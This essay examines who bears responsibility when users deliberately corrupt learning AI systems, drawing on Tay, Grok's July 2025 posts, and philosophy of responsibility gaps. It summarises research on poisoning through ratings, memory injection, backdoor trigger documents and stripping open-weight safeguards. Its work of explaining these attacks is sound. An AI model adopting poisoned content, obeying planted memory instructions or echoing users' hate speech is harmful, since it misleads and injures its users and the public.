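# Who is responsible when users deliberately corrupt a learning system

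## How users corrupt a learning system, and who might answer for it

A learning system is software whose later behaviour changes with the input it receives, whether through retraining, user feedback, stored memory or the conversation itself. Many chatbots and AI assistants work this way, and users corrupt them when they deliberately use these channels to make them worse. If somebody gets hurt as a result, at least two parties might be responsible, the company that released the system to the public and the users who set out to corrupt it. Moral philosophy and tort law (the law of civil wrongs, under which one person can claim compensation from another) have long dealt with cases where one party creates an opening and another exploits it, and learning software is a new and rather awkward example.

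### Tay

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), a post by Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, the company built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. A similar bot in China, XiaoIce, already had about 40 million users, and Microsoft wanted to know whether the idea would work elsewhere. The developers started with anonymised public data and added material from a staff that included improvisational comedians (Hernandez, *Microsoft Silences Its Tay AI Chatbot After Racist Rants*, 2016). Tay was to learn the rest from the public. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to tailor its speech to individual users.

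Within hours Tay was denying the Holocaust and insulting a prominent female game designer, as Ingram (2016) reported the next morning. Users had found that they could get it to post such things, and they kept doing so. Microsoft deleted many of the posts and took the bot offline just after midnight on 24 March. By then the account had sent more than 96,000 tweets.

It is harder to tell how much of this Tay learned than popular accounts suggest. Users produced many of the worst tweets by telling the bot to repeat something after them. Hernandez noticed that some remarks parroted users while others seemed to be Tay's own. *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (Scherer, 2016) describes Tay first echoing the trolls and soon making similar remarks unprompted. The difference matters because a slur changes how the bot behaves toward the next person only if the bot has learned it, rather than just repeated it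 on request. Lee's post mentions "a vulnerability" but does not identify it.

Microsoft explained itself three times in two days, and its account of who was to blame changed. One statement on 24 March, which Ingram quotes, blamed nobody: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." A fuller version the same day blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Hernandez and DW's *A racist machine* (2016) both quoted those words. Lee's post on 25 March, which Vanian (2016) called a mea culpa in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, still described a coordinated attack. Lee wrote that the company had put filters in place, run user studies with diverse groups, done stress tests, and prepared for many types of abuse. But he acknowledged that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack" and wrote, "We take full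 responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time."

Outsiders were divided in the same way. According to Scherer, most of that week's coverage focused on the trolls, and Raicu (2022) likewise writes in an ethics case study, *Learning from Tay’s Encounter with Social Media*, that users "intentionally mis-trained" the bot. Both halves of Lee's post can be true, since some people attacked Tay and the company that released it should have anticipated them.

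### Four routes

Tay ran on the technology of 2016. There are now four main ways to corrupt a learning system. They differ in who is affected and in whether the deployer (the organisation that offers the system to the public) could notice.

The simplest way to corrupt a model is to steer it within a single conversation. A user feeds it a false premise, talks it into a role, or tries a jailbreak, which is an input meant to get a model past its own refusals. The corruption ends when the conversation does. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), a paper on how models could learn from logged chats, makes the same point about helpful corrections. A model can use a correction while it is in view, but loses the improvement once the feedback is gone, unless someone trains on the log. Without that training, the model other users get is unchanged, though harm can still reach outsiders if the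 user publishes what the model wrote or acts on it. The deployer of a hosted system is well placed to notice, since every conversation runs through its service. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* counts content filters and full control over access among the tools such a deployer has. But it is harder to pick one bad chat out of millions in time to stop it.

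Corruption that affects later users or sessions requires something that persists after the chat, such as users' ratings. Companies periodically retrain their models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and they have tended to assume that any one malicious rater will have little effect among so many others. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested that assumption with a simulated attacker who could only write prompts and rate the answers, as an ordinary user can. They invented an animal, the "wag", and mixed 200 of the attacker's ratings into 1,800 ordinary ones. Before the training, a small open model picked the false claim that wags are real in 5 per cent of multiple-choice trials. Afterwards it did so in up to 65 per cent. With a piece of fake financial news, 100 bad ratings among 10,000 clean ones still produced a success rate of 73 per cent, against 34 per cent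 with no attack. The effect depended mostly on the absolute number of bad ratings, and adding good ones did little to reduce it.

On open questions about the invented animal and the fake news, however, the model went back to what it had known before, even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were bad. It took 5,000 bad ratings out of 10,000 to get false content into 16 per cent of its answers. Insecure computer code was much easier to implant and turned up in 60 per cent of open-ended solutions with the original mix. When Hillel and colleagues repeated the wag test with a second common training method, they got 11 per cent in multiple choice and 5 per cent in open answers. They call this comparable, but it looks a good deal weaker. They also used only small open models, and a commercial service may have filters that outsiders cannot test. The experiment shows that the mechanism exists but gives little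 indication of how exposed any given product is.

In the same paper, the model's scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed. This less striking result may matter more for deciding who is responsible, because a deployer who checked the retrained model only with routine benchmarks would have seen no sign of trouble.

User feedback has already skewed a real product for everyone who used it, though without malicious intent. In 2025 OpenAI explained that its 25 April update to ChatGPT had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It said that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that together the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". Users were presumably just rewarding answers they liked.

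Assistants also increasingly keep notes that they consult in later sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when hostile text in a web page, an email or a document gets into those notes. A single successful entry is enough, because the assistant later treats it as trusted knowledge and current systems have no robust way to track where it came from. Attacks on the two agent systems tested succeeded about half the time on average, and agents that wrote and consulted memory more readily were easier to exploit. Existing defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) gave only partial protection.

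Companies already attempt a commercial version of this. Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 attempts to plant lasting recommendations in the memories of AI assistants. Typically, a website offered a button to summarise its page, and the link behind it also carried an instruction to remember the site as a trusted source. The attempts came from 31 companies, all real businesses, including a security vendor. How well the attempts worked varied by assistant and over time. The person affected is the assistant's own user, who may have clicked the button weeks earlier and has no particular reason to suspect anything. The deployer holds the stored memory and can block known patterns. The user can often read the saved entries too, but may not think to look.

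Corrupting a private memory harms only one user, but corrupting a shared one can harm many. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that contamination can spread through shared memory and through messages between agents, and cites a simulation in which a jailbreak passed from agent to agent in populations of up to a million. Researchers are still building shared memory because it is useful. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) presents a design in which agents reuse experience gathered from many users while keeping each user's preferences separate. Its ethics statement asks for consent and for safeguards against unintended sharing between users, but these mostly concern privacy, which is a different problem from a false entry that the system shares with everyone as designed.

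Someone can also corrupt a system without using it. Data poisoning means planting material that a system will learn from in order to change its later behaviour. Malicious ratings are one form of it, but the material can also sit on a public web page until a developer, the organisation that builds and trains the model, collects it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the larger models learned from more clean text, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

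Anthropic, whose researchers ran the study with two British institutes, cautions that gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour, that earlier work had found harmful behaviours harder to implant, and that nobody yet knew whether the pattern would hold for larger models. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set, which is often the main obstacle. Defenders have some advantage, because they can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to the poison. Still, this route has the widest reach, since it can affect anyone who uses the model, including customers of firms that license it. It is also hard to notice, because a poisoned model behaves normally until somebody supplies the trigger, and a deployer that bought the model will usually never see the training data.

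The remaining route is to alter the model itself. This is easiest with open-weight models, whose numerical parameters, or weights, anyone can download. People can strip the safeguards from such a model quickly and cheaply. The UK AI Security Institute reports that a few dozen examples and some minutes of work are enough to defeat even training methods designed to resist tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have retrained thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards. This leaves the original model unchanged, so it affects only the people who encounter an altered copy. The developer generally cannot monitor the copies and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, cannot recall the weights.

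The original developer's main chance to act comes before release. In one collaboration that the UK institute describes, removing harmful material from the training data worked more than ten times better against malicious retraining than defences added afterwards. Someone who alters the model becomes a developer of sorts rather than an ordinary user, and also a deployer if they offer the altered model to others.

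### The parties, and what "responsible" means

There are four parties involved. The developer builds and trains the model, and the deployer offers the system to the public. The manipulating user deliberately gets it to behave in ways the deployer forbids or did not intend. The victim suffers the harm. One person or firm can have more than one of these roles, as Microsoft did when it both developed and deployed Tay. The victim may be a stranger, like the game designer Tay insulted, or another user, like the person whose assistant now favours some company's products. The manipulating user can also be the victim, as when someone jailbreaks a chatbot and is harmed by following its advice. People who plant documents on the web are harder to classify, since they may never have used the system or agreed to its terms, but for most purposes they raise the same questions as a manipulating user.

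Calling any of these parties responsible can mean at least four things, and arguments about AI often switch between them without saying so. It can mean only that they caused the harm, as a driver whose heart stops without warning causes the crash that follows. It can mean that they are blameworthy, which the driver is not, because blame depends on what people knew, what they intended and what they could have done instead. It can mean that they are legally liable, so that a court can make them pay. Someone can be liable without being blameworthy, or the reverse. An employer ordinarily pays for the damage its staff carelessly do at work, however well it chose and trained them, while plenty of cruel behaviour creates no legal liability. Finally, it can mean that they have a duty to prevent harm, which holds before anything has gone wrong. A lifeguard has that duty even when no swimmer is in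 trouble, while a sunbather on the same beach mostly doesn't.

Microsoft's statements about Tay look less contradictory when these senses of responsibility are kept separate. In citing a "coordinated effort," the company described the cause and strongly hinted that the users were to blame. Lee's acceptance of "full responsibility" concerned foresight, so it reads as an admission that the company had a duty to anticipate abuse and failed to do so. Neither statement is an admission of legal liability, and a court was unlikely to decide that question. Scherer, who had an article on AI regulation forthcoming at the time, doubted that anyone Tay had insulted would sue.

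Scherer was more interested in what would happen when systems used for serious work learned bad behaviour from the people around them. Two of his observations apply to nearly every case of lasting corruption. It may be hard to work out where a system learned a behaviour, and if the behaviour grew out of thousands of small contributions from different people, it might seem unfair to hold any one of them legally responsible. He therefore expected the law to give developers some duty to guard their systems against "corruption".

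If such a case did reach a court, much of the argument would use the terms of tort law. To prove negligence, the person suing has to show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and caused their loss by that failure. Strict liability needs no proof of carelessness, so someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the harm it does, however good the cage was. Under either rule the defendant's conduct must have caused the harm, and the usual starting point is the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without that conduct. In Tay's case this test settles little by itself, because the tweets depended on both the users' actions and Microsoft's decision to let strangers shape what the bot said in public.

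### The ladder

Tay produced insults and embarrassment, but no financial loss for anyone to compensate. An invented case with a physical injury and a fixed loss is a better test of responsibility. The invented system's learning rule is cruder than anything in the research on feedback and memory, but as in shared-memory designs, many users write to a store and every user gets answers from it.

A tool-hire firm offers its customers an assistant that answers questions about the equipment. The assistant learns from its chats every night and adopts a claim once 20 accounts have repeated it. One of the firm's ladders is rated for 100 kg. The holders of 40 accounts agree to teach the assistant that this ladder holds 200 kg. They repeat the claim in their chats, and the assistant adopts it. A customer relies on the assistant's answer about the ladder, climbs it and falls. The fall costs the customer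 $100,000.

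## What the deployer owes when its system learns from the public

In his post on Tay, Peter Lee accepted responsibility for failing to foresee one particular attack. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue that anyone who lets software learn from the public takes on a heavier duty of care than the maker of an ordinary program. They think Microsoft failed in that duty whether or not it could have predicted the attack. They base their argument on the unpredictability of learning software, which other philosophers have used to argue that nobody is to blame.

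### The extra burden of care

An ordinary program stops changing once it ships, and somebody understands its code well enough that they can usually trace a fault and send out a repair. A learning program keeps changing after release, so according to Miller and colleagues its developers, however competent, are unlikely ever to understand it as well as other programmers understand their work.

Microsoft's team may not have anticipated this attack, but they should have anticipated that Tay might do something unexpected. Developers know that their software can behave in ways they didn't foresee, so if they release it anyway, they are taking a risk with other people's interests and morally owe them extra precautions. Miller and colleagues adapt the legal maxim about ignorance of the law to say that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". They had written in 2008 that such ignorance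 is itself an ethical lapse, which designers share with buyers, the people who train neural networks and anyone who deploys the result.

They derive four duties for developers, though when another company deploys the system, that company will often be the one able to carry them out. First, software should do its early learning from volunteers in a controlled setting. They admire Candid, a social media app whose learning software scored people's posts and held back the worst, so that it learned about conversation without saying anything in public. Second, they want better law, including something like the review boards that vet university research on human subjects, and they doubt that such a board would have approved Tay. Third, developers should be unusually open about what they do not know. Fourth, developers should test more, filter more and wait longer before release than with ordinary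 software.

Miller and colleagues also call for close human monitoring, which they consider the bare minimum for Tay's first 24 hours. A web page for reporting problems is not enough. They claim that with proper monitoring, the public would have seen none of the offensive tweets, and the attackers would probably have concluded that Tay was immune.

That is true only if a person approves each tweet before it goes out. Tay sent 96,000 tweets in under a day, more than one a second. Checking them all at ten seconds each would have taken about 270 hours, or at least eleven people at a time around the clock. Microsoft could have staffed that for a day, but nobody could do it for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. A general duty to monitor therefore has to mean automatic filters, spot checks and somebody on shift with the authority to switch the chatbot off.

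### How much the argument proves

A developer can know that users could corrupt its system without knowing what they will teach it. The tool-hire firm does not know which falsehood its customers might plant, but it does know that the assistant will adopt any falsehood that enough accounts repeat. Microsoft's position in 2016 is harder to judge, since the company never explained publicly how the attack worked. Researchers have since measured how few bad ratings or planted documents it takes to change a model, so a deployer who now offers unpredictability as an excuse is partly claiming not to know published results.

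Expecting some misbehaviour is also different from foreseeing this attack. People who expect only unspecified trouble can take only general precautions, such as starting small and watching closely. So the general argument supports criticising Microsoft for opening Tay to all of Twitter at once. It also supports criticising Microsoft for supervising Tay too little, if it did, which Miller and colleagues say is unclear. It does not show that Microsoft should have found the specific vulnerability that the trolls exploited.

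There is some evidence that this kind of attack was predictable. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* reports that Tay had prepared responses on sensitive subjects such as the death of Eric Garner after a police officer put him in a chokehold. A company that prepares those answers presumably expects users to bring up race to see what the bot will say. Microsoft also had reason to doubt that XiaoIce's success would carry over to what Lee called "a radically different cultural environment" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*).

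Miller and colleagues treat Microsoft's filters and stress tests as a sign that it knew harm was possible. That seems right, but testing is also evidence of care. If it counted only against the company, the firms that tested most thoroughly would perversely bear the most blame. Responsibility depends on what the tests found and what the company did about it. Lee's post lists the kinds of testing but gives no results, and leaves unclear whether anyone knew of the vulnerability before release. At most, the testing suggests that Microsoft misjudged the risk, and makes it harder to argue that the company didn't care.

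A more serious worry is that the argument condemns too much. If ignorance of future behaviour never excuses anyone, the deployer of an open system can avoid blame only by not releasing it, however much care they take. Miller and colleagues sometimes come close to accepting this. They repeat their view from 2011 that artificial agents should be "boringly predictable", and they call it reckless to release software without a clear sense of the ways it might develop. By that standard, releasing almost any chatbot now on the market was reckless. The legal maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse doesn't help them much either. It is justified partly because people can look up the law, but on their own premises nobody can check in advance what a learning system will do.

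But their conclusion is milder. They would allow a limited release after thorough testing in a controlled setting, with warnings to the public about what might go wrong. Doctors who try a new drug don't know exactly what it will do either, so they are required to start with a few volunteers and watch them carefully. On this reading, which is the one worth keeping, ignorance doesn't forbid release but raises the standard of care, especially when more is at stake. A deployer that meets the higher standard and is still taken by surprise is not to blame.

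The ladder case is fairly clear. A wrong load limit can cripple someone, and the precautions are easy. The assistant updates only once a night, so an employee could read the new claims before they went live. Or the firm could stop the assistant from learning load limits at all, since the firm already has the right figures. The firm would be at fault for doing neither, even if nobody there had imagined 40 customers working together to mislead the assistant about a ladder. Tay is a harder case, because small talk has no list of right answers to check against.

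### The responsibility gap

Thirteen years earlier, Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) started from much the same premises and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Matthias holds that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the user through the operating manual. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows how candles burn, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

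Learning machines upset this arrangement because neither party knows what they will do. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to save battery power by galloping and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents did not ask for it. The designer cannot remove all such errors in advance, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. In effect, the designer hands some control to the machine's surroundings. Matthias concludes that society must either give up learning machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap in which no one can fairly be blamed for the harm that occurs.

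This partly describes Tay, since Microsoft did hand some of the control to Tay's surroundings on Twitter. But Matthias is asking who is responsible for what the machine did, while the complaint against Microsoft is about the decision to release it. He concedes in a footnote that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warning of its dangers, but he calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. The decision to release is the main point with Tay, and Microsoft had the obvious alternative of not releasing it. Matthias argues that we cannot do without learning machines for jobs like planetary exploration and medical diagnosis, but nobody needed Tay, which was meant to entertain 18-to-24-year-olds.

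Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) raise the same objection in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that a manager who puts a car on public roads, knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour, can deserve the blame for what it does. They are less sure about the engineers, who have less say in such decisions. They also think Matthias noticed only one of several gaps. For example, people can fail to explain themselves to those they affect, or fail to see that preventing harm is part of their job. The duty to prevent harm, which they call active responsibility, is close to what Miller and colleagues mean by the burden of care.

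Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Simpson and Müller find this acceptable if the risk is as low as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some blameless accidents are acceptable, but they object to letting engineers decide how low is low enough, because experts can honestly believe they did all that anyone could expect and still be wrong. Lee's list of precautions raises the same doubt, since it gives only the company's view of what was reasonable.

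Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that such a gap exists. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning: either we can trace the harm to a human being, who is then responsible, or we can't, in which case there is no fitting target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one. This second step is too quick. Looking for a culprit may be a mistake after an earthquake, but people set up learning machines, and someone injured by one can reasonably complain that those people should have put somebody in charge of it.

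Tigard argues more broadly that responsibility is a flexible practice that can extend to new technology. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, agree that we hold each other responsible all the time despite gaps in knowledge and control, but they object that Tigard never makes clear what justifies the practice.

Königs (2022) gives the most useful reply for corrupted systems in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*. He defines a gap as a case where it would be unfair to blame anyone because of the machine's autonomy. He points out that this autonomy does not excuse carelessness or malice. If an engineer releases a vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict, without trying to reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders, she is plainly to blame. So a gap can arise only where the harm comes from neither carelessness nor malice. Königs does not rule such cases out, but he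 thinks that people who worry about them have yet to describe them.

By that test, there is usually no responsibility gap when someone manipulates the system deliberately. The 40 account holders agreed to teach the assistant a false load limit, which was malicious or at least reckless, so somebody is to blame for the fall even if the firm did everything right. But the customer may not be able to find any of them, because the accounts may be anonymous. Each holder also did only a small part of the work.

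Users who corrupt a system may not be to blame for all the harm that follows, because the system may apply what it learned in ways they never had in mind. The rest of the harm is the deployer's fault or bad luck, depending on how careful the deployer was. Users can also skew a system without meaning any harm, as they may have done when their ratings helped make ChatGPT sycophantic. There is then no manipulator to blame, and responsibility depends on whether the company took enough care.

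Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the real problem is that too many people are responsible. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver still owes the parents an account of what happened, and it would be callous to shrug it off. Kiener extends this duty to everyone who contributes to a kind of harm they had an obligation to guard against. With AI, that can be so many people that asking all of them to answer for the harm is impractical, but picking out a few seems arbitrary.

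Kiener admits that most philosophers do not count this duty to answer as real moral responsibility. The duty is still the reason a deployer owes the public an explanation before anyone has shown that the deployer was careless. Lee's post was an incomplete explanation of this kind.

### Blaming the system itself

Miller and colleagues hold that the learning software shares responsibility with its developers and trainers. Several philosophers have defended some version of this view. A speaker at Oxford's Ethox Centre proposed that holding machines responsible may depend less on whether they are conscious than on rethinking what responsibility is. Danaher reports Christian List's argument that some AI systems resemble group agents, so we could give them a certain kind of moral and legal responsibility. Companies are group agents, and people blame them without supposing that they have feelings.

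*Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) summarises the usual objections to holding AI responsible, which are that it has no intentions of the relevant kind and that blame would mean nothing to it. Vallor and Vierkant note that even Tigard, who is open to giving machines some forms of responsibility, accepts that they cannot answer for themselves as moral agents.

The comparison with companies looks weak for these systems. A company has money to pay its victims and managers who can change course when people criticise them. The ladder assistant has neither. It is working as designed when it adopts the false load limit, and correcting it is a repair.

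Blaming a system that users have deliberately corrupted may also excuse both the attackers and the company that gave them the opportunity. In a radio commentary a few weeks after Tay, David Gunkel observed that Microsoft had apologised only for failing to anticipate the outcome and had treated the hate speech itself as Tay's fault, like a parent apologising for a badly behaved daughter. He thought people had begun to accept "it was the computer's fault" as an explanation.

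### Grok in July 2025

Nine years after Tay, Elon Musk's company xAI had similar trouble on the same network, by then called X. On 8 July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). At least some of these posts answered harmless questions. When one user asked Grok to identify a person in a screenshot, it gave a woman's name and added that she was celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* recounts.

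A few days later xAI published an apology, quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The company traced the problem to an update to the code that feeds the bot, and wrote that for 16 hours outdated code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, an old instruction had slipped into the system prompt, the standing text that a company gives its model ahead of anything users write. The instruction led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X. The update was meant to make Grok behave more like a human.

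On this account, the extremism came from users' posts, and xAI's own instruction made Grok copy it. Unlike Microsoft, xAI did not allege a coordinated attack in its apology, although it promised changes "to prevent further abuse". Musk had emphasized users' role more earlier in the week, when he wrote that Grok had been too compliant with their prompts and too eager to be manipulated.

Then, on 12 July, he blamed the model. In a post that Maginative quotes, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". This is hard to reconcile with the apology, which described the fault as independent of the underlying language model. Both could be partly right if the instruction brought out something the model had already learned in training, but outsiders cannot check this.

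Miller and colleagues define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. By xAI's account, Grok only read and matched what people had posted during those 16 hours, so it was not learning by that definition. The public result was still much the same as Tay's. The extra burden of care should therefore probably apply whenever a company lets strangers' words shape what its system says in public, whether or not the system retains anything afterwards.

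Unpredictability is also a poor excuse here. xAI had to test one instruction on the sort of posts people write on X, not foresee how a self-modifying program would develop over months. Tay had already shown what could happen when a chatbot copies its audience.

The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, so the 16 hours ended at about 3 p.m. the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's first statement, which came that evening. The company said that "since being made aware of the content" it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X, and it credited X's millions of users with helping it identify problems quickly. The public seems to have done much of the monitoring, and xAI announced this check only after the posts had gone out.

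## Whether a wrongdoer's free choice lessens the blame of those who made it possible

A deployer can admit that it was careless and still deny that it is to blame for what happened next. It only left an opening, and other people chose to use it. Microsoft came close to saying this about Tay when it complained of a coordinated effort to abuse the bot, and the tool-hire firm could say it about the ladder. Spelled out, the defence has two premises:

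1. The users who corrupted the system acted freely and knew what they were doing.
2. When several people contribute to a harm, responsibility for it belongs to the last of them who did wrong freely and knowingly.

It follows that only the users are at fault for the harm. The firm may have been careless, but it would have been just as careless if no one had taken advantage of it.

The first premise is often true, because people who set out to corrupt a system usually know that they are doing so. The 40 account holders, for example, agreed on a lie and told it. The premise is false for somebody who typed a joke without realising that the assistant would learn from it, and users can have other excuses. Whether the argument succeeds depends mostly on the second premise.

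### The last free wrongdoer

The second premise, that a wrongdoer's free choice lessens the blame of those who made it possible, is an ordinary moral view, not one that companies invented for their own convenience. A shopkeeper who sells kitchen knives knows that a few buyers in the country will stab someone this year, but hardly anyone thinks the shopkeeper shares the guilt. If other people's choices did not lessen our responsibility, we would all have to answer for whatever strangers did with the things we sold, said or left lying around. It also seems a little insulting to treat wrongdoers as if they had no choice, when they could have decided to behave.

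The best-known version of the idea comes from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry of the same name explains it in three steps. First, a cause must at least be necessary for its effect, or a necessary part of some set of conditions that is enough to produce it. Second, because far too many things pass that test (a house fire needs oxygen), Hart and Honoré count only free and informed human actions and freak coincidences as causes, and treat everything else as background. Third, an action or coincidence causes the result only if no other one comes in between. A voluntary act therefore starts a causal chain and cuts off any earlier one, so when users freely choose to corrupt a system, the firm's earlier carelessness is only a background condition, like the oxygen.

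Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, quotes the principle that a second person's "free, deliberate and informed" intervention "is normally held to relieve the first actor of criminal responsibility". The second person must not be acting in concert with the first, and must either intend the harm that occurs or recklessly risk it.

This is narrower than what the deployer needs. Hart and Honoré were describing how people normally assign criminal responsibility, and they required the second person to have intended or courted the harm that happened. Pranksters who teach a chatbot to swear have not courted everything else it may learn as a result. Another legal scholar, Glanville Williams, went further in 1989. Du Bois-Pedain (2021), in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, quotes his view that responsibility rests only with "the final wielder of human autonomy in the matter"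 and any accomplices. This is roughly the second premise. Williams conceded that his view was not "a scientific theory about the universe" and defended it as a rule for deciding who answers for what.

The rule matches the way people tend to think. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, draws on experimental psychology and concludes that Hart and Honoré's two principles, about abnormal events and about choice, are empirically well founded. But people can share a habit of thought without having a good reason for it. Sanford Kadish, who defended a similar view of criminal law, admitted that its source was "a bit mysterious", and Bazargan-Forward, borrowing Samuel Scheffler's phrase, calls it "an intuition in search of a foundation".

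Honoré did offer a foundation, which an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out. Crediting people with only a limited range of outcomes gives them a sense of who they are. When a student passes an exam, her parents, teachers, doctor and grant-giver all helped to make it possible. If they all shared the credit equally, the success would no longer be specially hers, and the same is true of failures.

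This seems right but incomplete. Only the student sat the exam, but a good teacher also deserves credit, and thanking the teacher takes no credit away from the student. In the same way, only the account holders lied to the assistant, so they alone are responsible for the lie, but that doesn't settle who is to blame for the fall.

In "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility" (1985), Michael Zimmerman concluded that there is nothing special about intervening agents when we allocate responsibility. He tentatively suggested that they seem special because other people's actions are often hard to foresee and control, so the consequences of our own actions are too. If that is the explanation, users' free choice lessens a deployer's blame only when the deployer could not have foreseen what they would do.

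In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man plants a bomb against a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing that the blast will almost certainly kill the guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, but it goes out. A stranger then relights it because he enjoys explosions. Under the standard legal doctrine, the first man did not cause the guard's death. But the doctrine gives the same answer if lightning relights the fuse. So if the first man seems less responsible for the death, the stranger's free choice cannot be the reason.

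Foresight does not fully explain the bomb case either, since the first man expected the guard to die and was surprised only by how it happened. The deployer of a corrupted chatbot, by contrast, can usually predict how the harm will come about but not the particular falsehood or slur.

Du Bois-Pedain reports that the philosopher Joel Feinberg held that the more predictable a human act is, voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the connection to whoever acted earlier. Feinberg also thought that the smaller the push a person needed, the more their act is simply their own. Tay's attackers were predictable and needed hardly any push, so the first idea supports holding Microsoft responsible, while the second supports holding the attackers responsible. Du Bois-Pedain adds that someone who consciously exploits another person's weakness cannot plead that the push was small. Microsoft was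 not exploiting the attackers, so it can fairly say that the hatred was theirs, but it still has to explain why it didn't expect them.

### An open gate and a crowbar

A night guard leaves a warehouse gate open, and a thief walks in and breaks open the crates with a crowbar he bought that afternoon from a hardware shop, where he behaved like any other customer. Suppose he needed both the open gate and the crowbar. His decision to steal was equally free in relation to both, yet the guard is partly to blame for the theft and the shopkeeper isn't. So a wrongdoer's free decision doesn't clear everyone who made the wrong possible.

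They differ in what they could have known and in what it was their job to do. The thief is equally free in both cases, so that freedom can't account for the difference.

Guards pose a more general problem for the second premise. A guard's job is to stop people who freely choose to steal. If a thief's free choice always cleared the guard, he could never be to blame for a theft, however badly he guarded. The same would be true of anyone who runs a content filter or decides which strangers an assistant may learn from.

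Bazargan-Forward describes another pair of cases. In the first, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. In the second, the worker forgets to set the parking brake when gales are forecast, and the wind pushes the bulldozer backward and does the damage. Bazargan-Forward thinks the worker is accountable in both cases. If the vandal gets away, the victims can demand compensation from the worker.

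The difference he finds is that the vandal also wrongs the worker, which the wind can't do. She uses his mistake for an end he rejects and leaves him owing money for the result. So the vandal commits two wrongs and the worker commits one, which helps explain why she is worse. Microsoft likewise had a real grievance against the people who turned its bot into a racist, but that grievance doesn't weaken the complaint that the game designer whom Tay insulted could make against Microsoft.

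Risk also explains some of the difference. Bazargan-Forward points out that the risk an enabler imposes is usually the product of two chances. If leaving the keys creates a 10 per cent chance of a joyride, and a joyride has a 50 per cent chance of ending in damage, the worker has imposed a 5 per cent risk and the vandal a 50 per cent risk.

The explanation that enablers are less to blame because the wrongdoer might never act is much weaker for a public chatbot. If only one user in 10,000 would ever try to corrupt the system, a deployer with a million users should expect about 100 to try. Someone is then almost certain to try, so opening the system to the public is nearly as risky as attacking it.

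Most deployers fall somewhere between the guard and the shopkeeper. A firm that lets any 20 accounts rewrite its safety information is close to the guard. If a jailbreak nobody had thought of defeats a firm's model, the firm is closer to the shopkeeper, as long as it made a serious effort to look for weaknesses. Microsoft, which released Tay, is somewhere in the middle, and its exact position depends on what its testers knew.

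### Fully to blame, but not alone

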